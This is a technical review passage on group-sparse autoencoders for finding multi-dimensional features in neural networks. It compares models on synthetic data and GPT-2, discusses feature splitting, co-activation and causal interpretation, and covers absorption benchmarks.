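The oracle receives the true subspaces of the four active features and fits the activation to them by least squares, so its score is a practical upper limit. The BSFs come close to that score with a single encoder pass.

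To allow for the SAE's smaller units, Fel and colleagues scored it using as many latents as each feature had dimensions, choosing the best-fitting ones, so a circle could use two latents and a sphere three. Half of the features were lines, which a single latent can represent perfectly. An SAE that recovered every line and none of the curved shapes would score 0.5, so the average of 0.53 may mean that the SAE failed almost entirely on the curved half. The average alone can't confirm this, but the plots of the curved features show scattered fragments.

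These scores are each model's best from a search over the number of groups, their size and the number active. The best Vanilla BSF had 256 groups of four latents, with four groups active, the same as the number of features in each activation. With a real network, a researcher would have no recovery score to guide this search.

### Mixtures and sums

SMixAE and MFA, both from 2026, also use units with several dimensions, but they did worse than the BSFs for different reasons.

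Francel's SMixAE compresses each of its units, called experts, to a few coordinates. The selected experts then pass through their own decoding matrices and a final shared matrix. The repair by Fel and colleagues, described earlier, removed the leaky ReLU and replaced selection across a batch with selection for each input.

Selection across a batch is useful if some inputs contain more features than others, but here every input contained exactly four. Part of the improvement to 0.85 may therefore come from a selection rule that fits this dataset better, and that part might not carry over to text.

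MFA, by Shafran and colleagues, is a mixture of factor analysers. It assumes that an activation arises in two steps. First, chance picks one component c. Then a point is drawn from a Gaussian distribution around that component's centre, spread mainly over a low-dimensional subspace:

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

Here μ_c is the centre, W_c contains the directions of the subspace, and z gives the position within it. To reconstruct an activation, the model averages the components' reconstructions, weighting each by the probability that its component produced the activation. The weights sum to 1 because, under the model, exactly one component produced the activation.

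Suppose one feature contributes (2, 0) and another contributes (0, 2), so the activation is (2, 2), and a separate component reconstructs each contribution. If the two components are equally probable, the average of their reconstructions is (1, 1), which has the right direction but half the length. Adding the reconstructions would give the correct activation.

A mixture that instead used a separate component for each combination of features would have no training examples for most of them, because there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four features out of 128 and only 300,000 examples. The point-based SAEs discussed earlier have the same problem, since they need a landmark for every pair of day and month.

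To repair MFA, Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but changed how it combines them. For each activation, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and fitted them jointly by least squares, with an optional short round of further training. The rise from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that MFA had learned useful subspaces even though it assumes only one component is active at a time. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because adding several components contradicts the probability model that produced them.

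### Learned groups compared with regrouped latents

The SAE in that experiment had no help identifying which latents belonged together. Jerpelea and Ananthram used data with nearly the same design but gave their SAE some help. Their Grassmannian BSF had 256 groups of three latents, with four groups active, and their SAE had the same number of parameters and twelve active latents.

After training the SAE, they grouped its latents by two methods that rely on how the latents fire. They repeated the comparison on data in which some features tended to occur together:

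| Method | Recovery R², independent features | Recovery R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With independent features, regrouping closed more than half the gap between the SAE and the BSF. With correlated features, ValuePCA lost most of its benefit, because latents from two separate features now fired together and looked like parts of one. Partial correlation measures how two latents vary together after accounting for the others, which probably explains why it lost less. The BSF doesn't use firing statistics to form its groups, and its score stayed the same. Since related concepts often appear in the same text, the correlated column probably better predicts how regrouping would perform on a language model.

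Fel and colleagues reported scores of about 0.95 on similar data, but the two groups' results aren't comparable. Fel and colleagues chose the best of many configurations, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram fixed one in advance. The models also differ. Fel and colleagues' best Vanilla BSF had groups of four and a separate encoder, and even their Grassmannian BSF learns a scale factor that Jerpelea and Ananthram left out.

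The scoring may also differ. Fel and colleagues measured recovery only on inputs that contained the feature, and left out features that were rarely active. Jerpelea and Ananthram mention no such restriction. If they scored all inputs, a group's score would also fall when it fired in the absence of its feature. Neither paper shows how much each difference matters. The lower figure gives an idea of what a BSF achieves at one sensible setting without a search.

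### Stability over ten runs

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same data with different random starts. Lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always had one group that recovered them well. The other shapes, such as circles, disks and Swiss rolls, had such a group in only some runs. The number of dimensions doesn't explain this pattern, because spheres and Swiss rolls both need three.

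Each feature was captured by a single group in at least one of the ten runs, so the model could represent each one. Most groups in one run had a clear counterpart in another that fired on the same inputs. The exceptions were mainly groups for features that tended to split. The results were much the same on correlated data.

This test is weaker than Nelson and colleagues' definition, which also requires the directions and coefficients to agree. Two groups can fire on the same inputs and still capture different axes of a feature.

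### Splits into two groups

Next, Jerpelea and Ananthram counted how many groups each feature needed to reach an R² above 0.8. Every feature needed one, two, or more than eight, and they counted those that needed more than eight as not recovered. Some features therefore split across groups even though the data were noiseless, the groups were large enough and the number of active groups was correct.

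Changing the number of groups to 128 or 512 didn't stop the splitting. Some features still took two groups when there were 128, exactly one for each feature. Increasing the number of active groups from four to six or eight caused more splitting, and with eight, every feature split. The Top-k rule selects eight groups even though an activation has only four features, and the extra groups are useful only if they divide those features between them.

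Allowing too few active units instead makes latents mix features, at least when each latent is a single direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Suppose both features have strength 1 and each latent starts on its own feature. Tilting the first latent by 5.7° towards the second feature raises the squared error on the first feature alone from 0 to 0.01. When both features are present, the same tilt lowers the error from 1 to 0.80. A small tilt therefore reduces the average error unless the features almost never occur together, so the best latents mix the two. The proof doesn't cover groups, but it suggests that limiting the number of active groups to fewer than the true number of features would also cause mixing.

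When the BSF split a shape, two groups tended to capture different axes of it, rather than different stretches as in the tiling by ordinary SAEs. Each group then produced a flattened version of the shape, and the two versions added up to the whole.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both groups in a pair began to specialise in the feature at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more alike, reaching about twice the overlap of random pairs, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suggest that both groups first learn the feature's strongest axis, and that each then learns only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. They think that once each group supplies something the other lacks, gradient descent does not remove either.

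They admit this explanation is incomplete. Two groups with complementary axes would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, but this uses two of the four places. The pairs fired together more often than chance would predict, but still not often. The auxiliary loss for inactive groups and a gradual reduction in the number of active groups both had little effect on splitting. The paired latents in the earlier 1,600-circle experiments also covered each circle several times over, so extra groups per feature are not unique to BSFs.

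SASA's nuclear-norm penalty discourages two groups from each covering part of a circle, but it might not prevent them from splitting the axes of a sphere. If one group takes two axes and another takes the third, their singular values have the same sum as those of a single group with all three. The penalty is therefore the same, and only the limit on active groups discourages the split.

### Making overlapping groups compete

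Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which acts on pairs of groups before they have moved apart. For each input, it works as follows:

1. It ranks the groups by norm and accepts the strongest.
2. It compares the next group with those already accepted. If their overlap is above 0.1, it skips the new group and records a win for the accepted one.
3. Otherwise, it accepts the new group, and continues until it has k groups.
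4. If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins becomes the permanent winner, and the rule excludes the other whenever they meet again.

The overlap here counts only directions that the groups use. The competition begins after about 16 passes through the data, to give the groups time to specialise.

The method uses two thresholds because, early in training, pairs of groups that are splitting one feature look the same as pairs that overlap for a time and then settle on different features. The researchers report that the lower threshold catches true splits only about a third of the time, so exclusions based on it apply to one input at a time. If two groups share a feature, excluding one forces the other to reconstruct the whole feature. Each group is kept on some inputs, so both learn more of the feature and their overlap rises past 0.5. Exclusion does not push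 groups for different features to become alike.

On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90, and the mean R² also rose. The mean R² in the comparison with the SAE was also 0.77, but only by coincidence.

The rule also addresses a weakness of ordinary group Top-k, which can select a near-copy of a strong group and miss a weaker feature. But it treats overlapping groups as duplicates, which is reasonable for randomly oriented features. In a language model, two related concepts might share a direction and still be distinct, and the rule could then suppress one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram report its benefits only for artificial data.

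### Data made to fit the model

The main objection to all these tests is that the data follow the assumptions built into the models. A BSF models each activation as a sum of a few points from low-dimensional subspaces, and the researchers generated the data that way. If each activation had come from a single component, MFA's assumptions would have matched the data. Fel and colleagues present the sum as a hypothesis about neural networks, and their test can't confirm it.

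The tests were also easier in other ways than tests on real activations. The models had the right number of active groups, and the groups were large enough for every feature. Fel and colleagues gave all features the same average size and made them equally likely to occur. The subspaces of their 128 features have about 237 dimensions in total and share a 128-dimensional space, which is much less crowded than people assume when they build SAEs for language models. Their data also had no feature that occurs only when another is present, the situation that causes absorption in ordinary SAEs.

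Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder made two runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but this gain didn't carry over to activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. There, the overlap between the active latents of two runs was only 38%, compared with 63% for a simpler SAE that also allows negative coefficients. The five-step encoder still had the lowest reconstruction error, so better reconstruction did not bring more consistent latents.

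The tests can still answer some questions that don't depend on how real networks are built, such as whether a fast encoder can choose groups well. The theory doesn't guarantee this, but the BSFs' scores show that one encoder pass can recover most features in a problem of this size.

Features split even when the data was clean and the number of active groups was set correctly, so noise or a poor setting can't be the only cause, and researchers should expect splits in real networks too. The ordinary SAE failed to represent circles and spheres as units even though the data contained them, so their absence from an SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that a network lacks them.

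Conversely, a group that uses three dimensions doesn't necessarily contain a three-dimensional feature, because a single group can merge several unrelated lines. Researchers can look up which features the group has captured when the data is artificial, but with a real network they have to judge from the arrangement of the group's coordinates and the effects of changing them.

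## What joint activation says about causal structure

When the latents in a group activate together, this can suggest, without establishing, that their concepts are causally connected. The concepts might cause or imply one another in the world that the data describes, or the group's subspace might act as one variable in the network's computation. Causal structure in the world can differ from causal structure in the network. For example, features for rain and umbrellas would often be active together in a language model, and removing the umbrella feature might make the model less likely to predict the word "rain", because umbrellas are a clue to rain. The model's prediction of rain would then depend on umbrellas, even though in the world it is rain that causes people to use umbrellas.

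### Why features fire together

Several arrangements can make two directions active on the same input:

- One variable may need several coordinates, as the weekday ring does.
- Two features may have a common cause, such as the type of document.
- One feature may imply another. Every elephant is an animal, although being an elephant doesn't cause anything to be an animal.
- The data may contain only combinations that fit together, such as the parts of a bicycle.
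- Writers may simply have a habit of mentioning two things together, such as salt and pepper.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) show how document type can affect which latents fire together. They recorded which latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B fired within the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. Sorting the latents into two clusters by co-activation alone gave one cluster for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three clusters, the English part split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers. The clusters also occupied different regions of the activation space, so even when latents that fire together have similar decoder directions, a common cause such as document type may still explain their joint activation.

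Latents in a group have to be active on the same token, which is a stricter condition. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted co-activation per token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of latents, they compared the observed rate with the product of the two latents' frequencies, the rate expected if the latents were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than this and some much more often, though the excess shrank as the SAEs grew larger. In Gemma-2-2B, the marker at the start of each text produced so much co-activation that they had to exclude it.

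Clarke and colleagues also found co-activation that seemed to come from ambiguity. One cluster of latents in GPT-2 responded to the word "how". Clear questions activated mainly one latent, and phrases like "how difficult this issue is" activated mainly another. A phrase such as "how I train you", which could begin a question or a statement, activated both. They suggest that the latents may represent the model's uncertainty between the two readings, in which case the latents activate together because the readings are alternatives.

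The bicycle example comes from *Beyond the Black Box* by Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), a study of models that generate images. If "bicycle" were only a common cause of wheels, frame and handlebars, the parts would vary independently in images of bicycles, and a wheel could appear detached from the frame. Kong and colleagues instead treat the bicycle as an effect of its parts. Only some arrangements of parts make a bicycle, so the parts depend on one another even when we know the image shows a bicycle.

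### What the group penalty rewards

The group lasso penalty has no term for any of these differences. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and strength 1, and both are active on a share p of inputs. On those inputs they add 2 to the penalty if they are in separate groups, but only √2 if they share a group. When just one is active, the penalty is 1 either way. Sharing a group therefore lowers the average penalty by (2 − √2)p, or about 0.59p, before multiplying by λ. This is arithmetic from the penalty's formula, not a published result, and so are the figures below:

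| Relation between the features | Frequency of each | Frequency of both (p) | Reduction in the average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Each occurs at random in half of all code, which is a fifth of the text | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| The first implies the second | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| Always together | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.059 |

The two features in the first row have an average penalty of 0.2 in separate groups, and grouping them lowers it by 3%. For the pair in the last row, the reduction is 29%. That pair could be two coordinates of one variable or two unrelated things that writers always mention together. An implication with the same p gives the same reduction. Even independent features have a slightly lower penalty in a shared group.

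Rules that count active groups have the same limitation, because the saving from a shared group again depends only on p. Unlike conditional frequencies, p also has no direction. In the third row, the second feature is active whenever the first is, but the first is active on only a third of the inputs that contain the second. A researcher could detect this implication by measuring both conditional frequencies, but the penalty uses neither.

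A low p doesn't show that two features belong to different variables. Each day token names only one day, so if a network gave every day its own orthogonal direction, p would be zero for each pair. Grouping these directions would not lower the penalty, even though the days are values of one variable. On the weekday ring, by contrast, most days have nonzero values on both coordinates.

### Tests of whether a feature divides

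Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, devised statistical tests for whether a multi-dimensional feature is really a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
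- The feature is a mixture if its values come from two distributions that do not overlap, and b is always zero in one of them.

These probabilities are all computed only over inputs on which the feature is active. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. The two occur together in any description of a place, but you can infer little about one from the other. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction.

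Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the tests use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and is zero if they are independent. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each from a 40 × 40 grid of counts. A low score means the feature is close to separable.

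The mixture index is the largest share of points that any narrow band can contain:

M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²])

Here v sets the band's orientation and c its position, and ε is 0.1. A high index suggests that the feature often lies in a lower-dimensional space. If seven days are spaced evenly around a ring, a band can contain at most two, so the index is 29%. If each day instead had its own orthogonal direction, a band could contain six, for an index of 86%.

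Engels and colleagues applied the tests to 1,000 clusters of decoder directions from GPT-2 SAEs. They had already found rings for days, months and years by eye. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th when the two scores were multiplied. Another way of combining the scores moved the months to 105th, so the ranking depends on the method.

The tests can detect some groups that a penalty would wrongly favour. Two independent features that always appear together are separable. A group that combines "elephant" and "animal" is a mixture if most animals in the data are not elephants, because the elephant coordinate is then usually zero.

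But coordinates can be dependent even when they represent separate concepts. Suppose a group stores the latitude and average temperature of places. Temperature is highest near the equator and falls towards both poles, so the points form an arch, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The group would probably count as irreducible, although it contains two concepts, one of which affects the other. If the relation were linear with Gaussian scatter, a rotation would make the coordinates independent, and the same test would call the group separable. The result depends on the shape of the relation and would be the same if temperature determined latitude.

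Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and give an alternative that uses interventions. Under the alternative, a subspace represents the information for a task if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two orthogonal subspaces that each meet this condition, and if running them through the model separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running them together. They did not make this their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts, which rules out searching for unknown features.

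### Changing the contents of a subspace

To find out whether language models use the rings, Engels and colleagues tested them on 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral-7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though its activations also contain the rings. A model can therefore have a ring without being able to use it for this task.

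For Mistral and Llama, they changed the activation at the token that names the day or month:

1. They took the five directions along which the activations varied most and fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle.
2. They replaced the day's position on the circle with the position of another day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that other copies of the information could not affect the answer.

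In early layers, this intervention shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than replacing the contents of all five directions and leaving the rest unchanged. In a further test, the activation was moved to points on and off the circle, from its centre to twice its radius. Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day.

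The dependence on angle is better evidence of a single variable than a successful swap. Swapping the contents of a plane would also work if the plane held two variables, such as latitude and longitude, because the swap replaces both. But a higher latitude means a place further north whatever the longitude, while the effect of changing one coordinate of the ring depends on the other coordinate. In the idealised ring of weekdays, reversing the sign of the second coordinate turns Tuesday into Sunday but Thursday into Friday.

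Engels and colleagues also repeated the swap in a plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. They measured the effect by how far the original answer's score fell below the new answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average gap was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the days. When they used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the gap was 2.32 for the SAE plane, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. Researchers have since moved or removed the contents of learned groups in similar ways, for months and days in language models and for visual features in image models.

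### Modules made from latents that fire together

Researchers can also use interventions to test sets of latents grouped by co-activation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this in Gemma-2-2B, with one ordinary SAE per layer. For a prompt such as one asking for China's capital, they kept the five most active latents at each token. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9, then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. Each remaining set of connected latents, which they call a component, was a candidate module.

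The links point from earlier to later layers because the network computes its layers in that order. The correlation alone doesn't show that the earlier latent affects the later one. If two latents fire only on the same single token of the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, but both could be responding to the word "China" independently.

Deng and colleagues therefore set the latents of each component to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. Without the China component, the model's most likely answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid. They then combined removal with amplification, for example by removing the China component and strengthening the Nigeria component, which changed the answer from Beijing to Abuja. A change counted as successful if the model gave the answer that matched the strengthened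 component:

| What they changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as "capital of" | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components, so the success does not depend on one phrasing. For verbs, changing the relation never worked when the target was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense.

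The researchers used more than co-activation to find these modules. For country facts, they chose components by the effect of removing them, and for the other two tasks they combined several components that had large effects. Published descriptions of the latents often didn't help. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. The interventions are good evidence that the chosen components affect the answers to these prompts, but they don't test the individual links between latents. Testing those would require changing an earlier latent and measuring the response of a later one.

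A cluster found by Clarke and colleagues shows how a module can contain more than one variable. In the first layer of GPT-2, seven latents each responded to one day of the week, and an eighth fired with all of them. The eighth marked tokens without a leading space, as in "Monday" rather than " Monday", though viewed alone it looked like a second latent for Tuesday. The seven day latents fired only on their own days, so they were connected in the cluster through the eighth latent.

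Another cluster better fits the idea of one variable with several coordinates. In Gemma-2-2B, it fired on the word "of" after expressions of quantity. One latent was active in every case, another responded most to "some of", and a third to "all of". The balance between the last two changed with the amount. "Many of" activated the "some" latent more, and "almost all of" activated the "all" latent more.

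### Values that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the fact that a variable can take only one value at a time. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". They argue that the directions for these values can therefore overlap without interfering, but that a network benefits from keeping different variables at right angles.

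They checked this with a small network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two sets of 20, and at most one feature from each set was active at a time. After training, features from the same set overlapped, while those from different sets were orthogonal. Each set occupied a five-dimensional subspace.

The method finds these subspaces without being given the features. It rotates the activation space, splits the new coordinates into blocks, and finds each activation's nearest neighbour within every block. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the distances between these neighbours. Points in a block that contains one variable lie near a few lines and have close neighbours, while points in a block that mixes coordinates from two variables spread out over the variables' combinations. When the mutual information between two blocks stays above a threshold, the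 method merges them.

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on GPT-2 Small, using computations that other researchers had already traced. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous token, then replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was. The Gini coefficient they used is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has nearly all of the effect. Averaged over five tests and three versions of the measure, their subspaces scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. But in two of the five tests, the best alternative scored higher before Huang and Hahn adjusted for subspace size and variance.

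This is direct evidence that some subspaces act as variables in the network, and the method found them without relying on latents that fire together. Unlike the groups of a group-sparse autoencoder, these subspaces are all orthogonal to each other and together fill the activation space. The method favours subspaces that are statistically independent, so it may merge two variables that are closely related in the data, such as rain and umbrellas, even if the network computes them separately.

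### Concepts that never occur apart

Some pairs of concepts can't be separated using observed activations alone. Suppose two concepts have directions a and b and always occur together with the same strength s. Their joint contribution is s(a + b), and any other two directions with the same sum explain the data equally well, no matter how much data of this kind is collected. An autoencoder can reconstruct the contribution with one latent along a + b, so training doesn't favor learning the two directions separately.

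If the strengths of the two concepts vary separately, the points fill a plane, which a group can learn, but the group norm doesn't show which direction belongs to which concept. The rotation used in the separability test can find the directions if they are orthogonal and the two strengths are independent and not both Gaussian.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it won't separate them. It needs examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.

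Such examples are easy to write for sentiment and topic, but not for an implication, since no text describes an elephant that is not an animal. A researcher could instead change one of the directions inside the network, but would first need to know which concept each direction represents, and inputs that always contain both concepts may not reveal this.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the kind of evidence they need, following a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

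- An association says that two things vary together. A learned group is evidence of this kind.
- An intervention says what happens on average when a researcher changes something. Removing a group and measuring the change in output is an example.
- A counterfactual says what would have happened for one particular input if something inside the network had been different.

They argue that interpretability papers often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. If a latent's activity predicts that a model will refuse a request, the latent might cause the refusal, or an earlier feature might cause both. Intervening on the latent can distinguish these possibilities, but an effect on the tested prompts doesn't prove that the latent is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other prompts. Deng and colleagues' results support the claim that intervening on their components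 has an effect on the tested prompts.

One objection is that this demands more than practical work needs. Researchers have used steering directions to make models refuse requests without proving that the directions are unique. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge such successes but reply that causal analysis helps predict when they will carry over to new conditions. The standard of proof for a group-sparse autoencoder therefore depends on the claim. A reliable intervention is enough for using a group to change a model's answers, but claiming that the group is the model's variable for weekdays also requires ruling out other subspaces that would fit the same evidence.

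### Designs that build in implication

Two designs try to represent relations between general and specific concepts directly. Li and Ren divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next, so the last group's penalty is a sixteenth of the first's. They report that their design reduces absorption, which they attribute to a uniform penalty.

The graded penalty doesn't require a general latent to be active whenever a specific one is. Li and Ren say that negative correlations between groups confirm a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, that interpretation is puzzling, because a specific concept that implies a general one should correlate positively with it. "Elephant" and "animal", for example, occur together more often than they would by chance. One would expect negative correlations if the specific latent had replaced the general one.

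The hierarchical SAE that Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, propose enforces the implication. Each latent of a main SAE is a parent with its own small SAE, whose latents are its children. The reconstruction adds up the contributions of the active parents:

x̂ = Σ_j (z_j d_j + U_j · SAE_j(P_j x))

The term z_j d_j is the parent's own contribution. The matrix P_j maps the activation to a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE selects one child, and U_j maps the result back. A child's term appears only if its parent is active. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

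Muchane and colleagues trained the model on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 32 active parents per token. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary Top-k SAE, as they expected, since the children add capacity. It also showed less absorption of first-letter features. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a maximum of 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, down from 9.8 with the ordinary SAE. The two languages still shared fewer than half of their top eight latents on average.

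These results suggest that the hierarchy is useful, but the formula makes every child depend on its parent, so that dependence is not itself a finding. The learned pairs are also related in several different ways, so someone who finds a child under a parent still has to work out how the two concepts are related. A parent for question words has "What", "Where" and "Who" as children, which are kinds of question word. A parent for marriage has a child for divorce, which is not a kind of marriage, and a parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford, which is a place within it.

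### From co-activation to a causal graph

A causal graph, whose arrows show which features affect which, would go further than any of these designs. As of October 2026, no published work appears to infer such a graph from the joint activation of groups.

Kong and colleagues come closest, though they use a different kind of evidence. They prove that one can recover each concept in a hierarchy separately under certain conditions, mainly that the graph has few connections. They also extract concept graphs from text-to-image diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many steps. They assign abstract concepts to the early, noisy steps and fine details to the late ones, and use the resulting features to steer the images. The proof assumes that the simplest graph that explains the data is the true one, so the reliability of the extracted graphs depends on that assumption.

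Inferring a graph from group activity would also be difficult because two groups may fire together when the first affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both. Accounting for the other groups, as the Ising couplings described earlier do for single latents, can remove some indirect links. But those couplings are symmetric, so they don't show the direction of the remaining links.

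The autoencoder also creates dependencies of its own. Group Top-k fixes the number of active groups, so each active group leaves fewer places for the rest. If each token activates 20 of 4,096 groups, chosen uniformly at random, any two groups fire together about 5% less often than they would if they were independent. Absorption can distort the graph more severely. If a group for elephants takes over the content of a group for animals, the two never fire together on elephants, which would suggest that being an elephant rules out being an animal.

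## Evidence from language models

The most detailed results for group-sparse autoencoders on text come from two teams that studied layer 7 of GPT-2. One team, which had tested paired latents on 1,600 artificial circles, found little on GPT-2 that it considered useful. The other team, Dalili and Mahdavi, reports clear gains for SASA on some tests but worse reconstruction.

### Paired latents on GPT-2

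The earlier team tested an autoencoder that grouped its latents in pairs, with a group lasso penalty, against an ordinary ReLU SAE. At equal sparsity, the paired model explained slightly more variance and preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better. The team was unsure whether this result was to be expected, or even desirable, and noted that ReLU SAEs were no longer the best available.

In many pairs, the two latents fired on almost the same inputs, so their Jaccard similarity was very high. They could have described two aspects of one feature, but copies of the same latent also fire together, and the team found a lot of duplication. When the team plotted individual pairs, some planes looked interpretable, but none had striking structure. The team thought clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE might have turned up the same examples.

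The months provided a more direct test. The team took sentences from the Pile that end in the name of a month, found the 25 latents most active on them, and rebuilt the activations from those latents alone. With either model, the months formed a circle in the third and fourth principal components. The ReLU latents mostly fired on single months, while many of the paired latents fired on several neighbouring ones, which would be expected if the pairs had begun to learn the plane of the circle. About half of the 25 paired latents also had their partner among the 25. The penalty changed how the latents divided the circle but did not collect it in one group. Both models still needed many latents to span the plane of the months, and the same was true for weekdays.

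The slight gain in reconstruction disappeared when the team replaced the penalty with a gated design or a Top-k rule. Top-k did especially badly, and the team didn't investigate why. SASA also uses group Top-k on this layer, with much better results, so the rule is probably not the cause. SASA has larger groups, allows negative coefficients and has an auxiliary loss for inactive latents, and any of these could explain the difference.

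Looking back, the team doubted that it could tell multi-dimensional features from one-dimensional features that are merely correlated. It could check its results only against the few known circles. The team also doubted that a dictionary was the right tool. In the embedding layer, for example, an SAE with one latent per vocabulary token reconstructs every embedding perfectly with a single active latent. But the tokens probably form more multi-dimensional shapes than there are tokens, because one token can belong to several shapes. Groups that don't share latents can't represent this without duplicating latents.

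### How SASA was trained

Dalili and Mahdavi first compared SASA with published ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, giving SASA half the training data and half as many decoder directions:

| | Decoder directions | Training tokens | Active latents per token | CE score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ReLU SAE | 24,576 | 300 million | 60 | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| GPT-2, SASA | 12,288 | 150 million | 60 | 97.1% | 98.8% |
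| Mistral-7B, ReLU SAE | 65,536 | 1 billion | 285 | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SASA | 32,768 | 500 million | 80 | 95.1% | 98.6% |

The CE score, used earlier to compare group sizes, measures prediction quality. A score of 100% means no loss of quality, and 0% is the score when zeros replace the activations.

Halving the data saves a good deal of computing time. On Mistral-7B, collecting the activations for a million tokens took about 197 seconds, while running and updating the autoencoder took about 8. Using 500 million fewer tokens therefore saves roughly 27 hours of collection. But this comparison can't show that grouping makes the saving possible, because the baselines are an older design that other researchers trained, and a newer ordinary SAE might also work with half the data.

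A second set of GPT-2 comparisons better isolates the effect of grouping, because every autoencoder has 24,576 decoder directions, trains on 300 million tokens, and has 60, 120 or 240 active latents per token. SASA therefore activates 10, 20 or 40 of its 4,096 groups of six latents. The baselines are a Top-k SAE; a BatchTopK SAE, which selects latents across a whole batch; and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

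### Absorption

Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption with the first-letter benchmark of Chanin and colleagues. A linear probe finds the direction in GPT-2's activations that indicates a word's first letter. For each letter, the benchmark then selects the main latents, which are those that best predict it, adding another only if it clearly improves the prediction. On some words, the main latents account for less than the activation's full component along the probe direction, and other latents supply the rest. Mean absorption measures how much these other latents supply. Full absorption counts only the cases where all the main latents are zero and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the first-letter information.

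They also built a version with ten concept families of 4 to 16 members each, such as the weekdays. It tests whether the unit that detects a family keeps responding to every member. These are the mean absorption scores for both versions, where lower is better:

| | First letters, 60 active | 120 active | 240 active | Families, 60 active | 120 active | 240 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
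| BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Matryoshka | 17.9% | 37.5% | 52.1% | 32.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| SASA | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |

SASA's advantage on families is large and fairly consistent. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the comparison with half and with twice as many decoder directions, and SASA had the lowest mean in all nine combinations of size and sparsity, though one was practically a tie. On first letters, it had the lowest mean in only four of the nine, and two of those leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. However, it had the lowest score for full absorption of first letters in eight of the nine.

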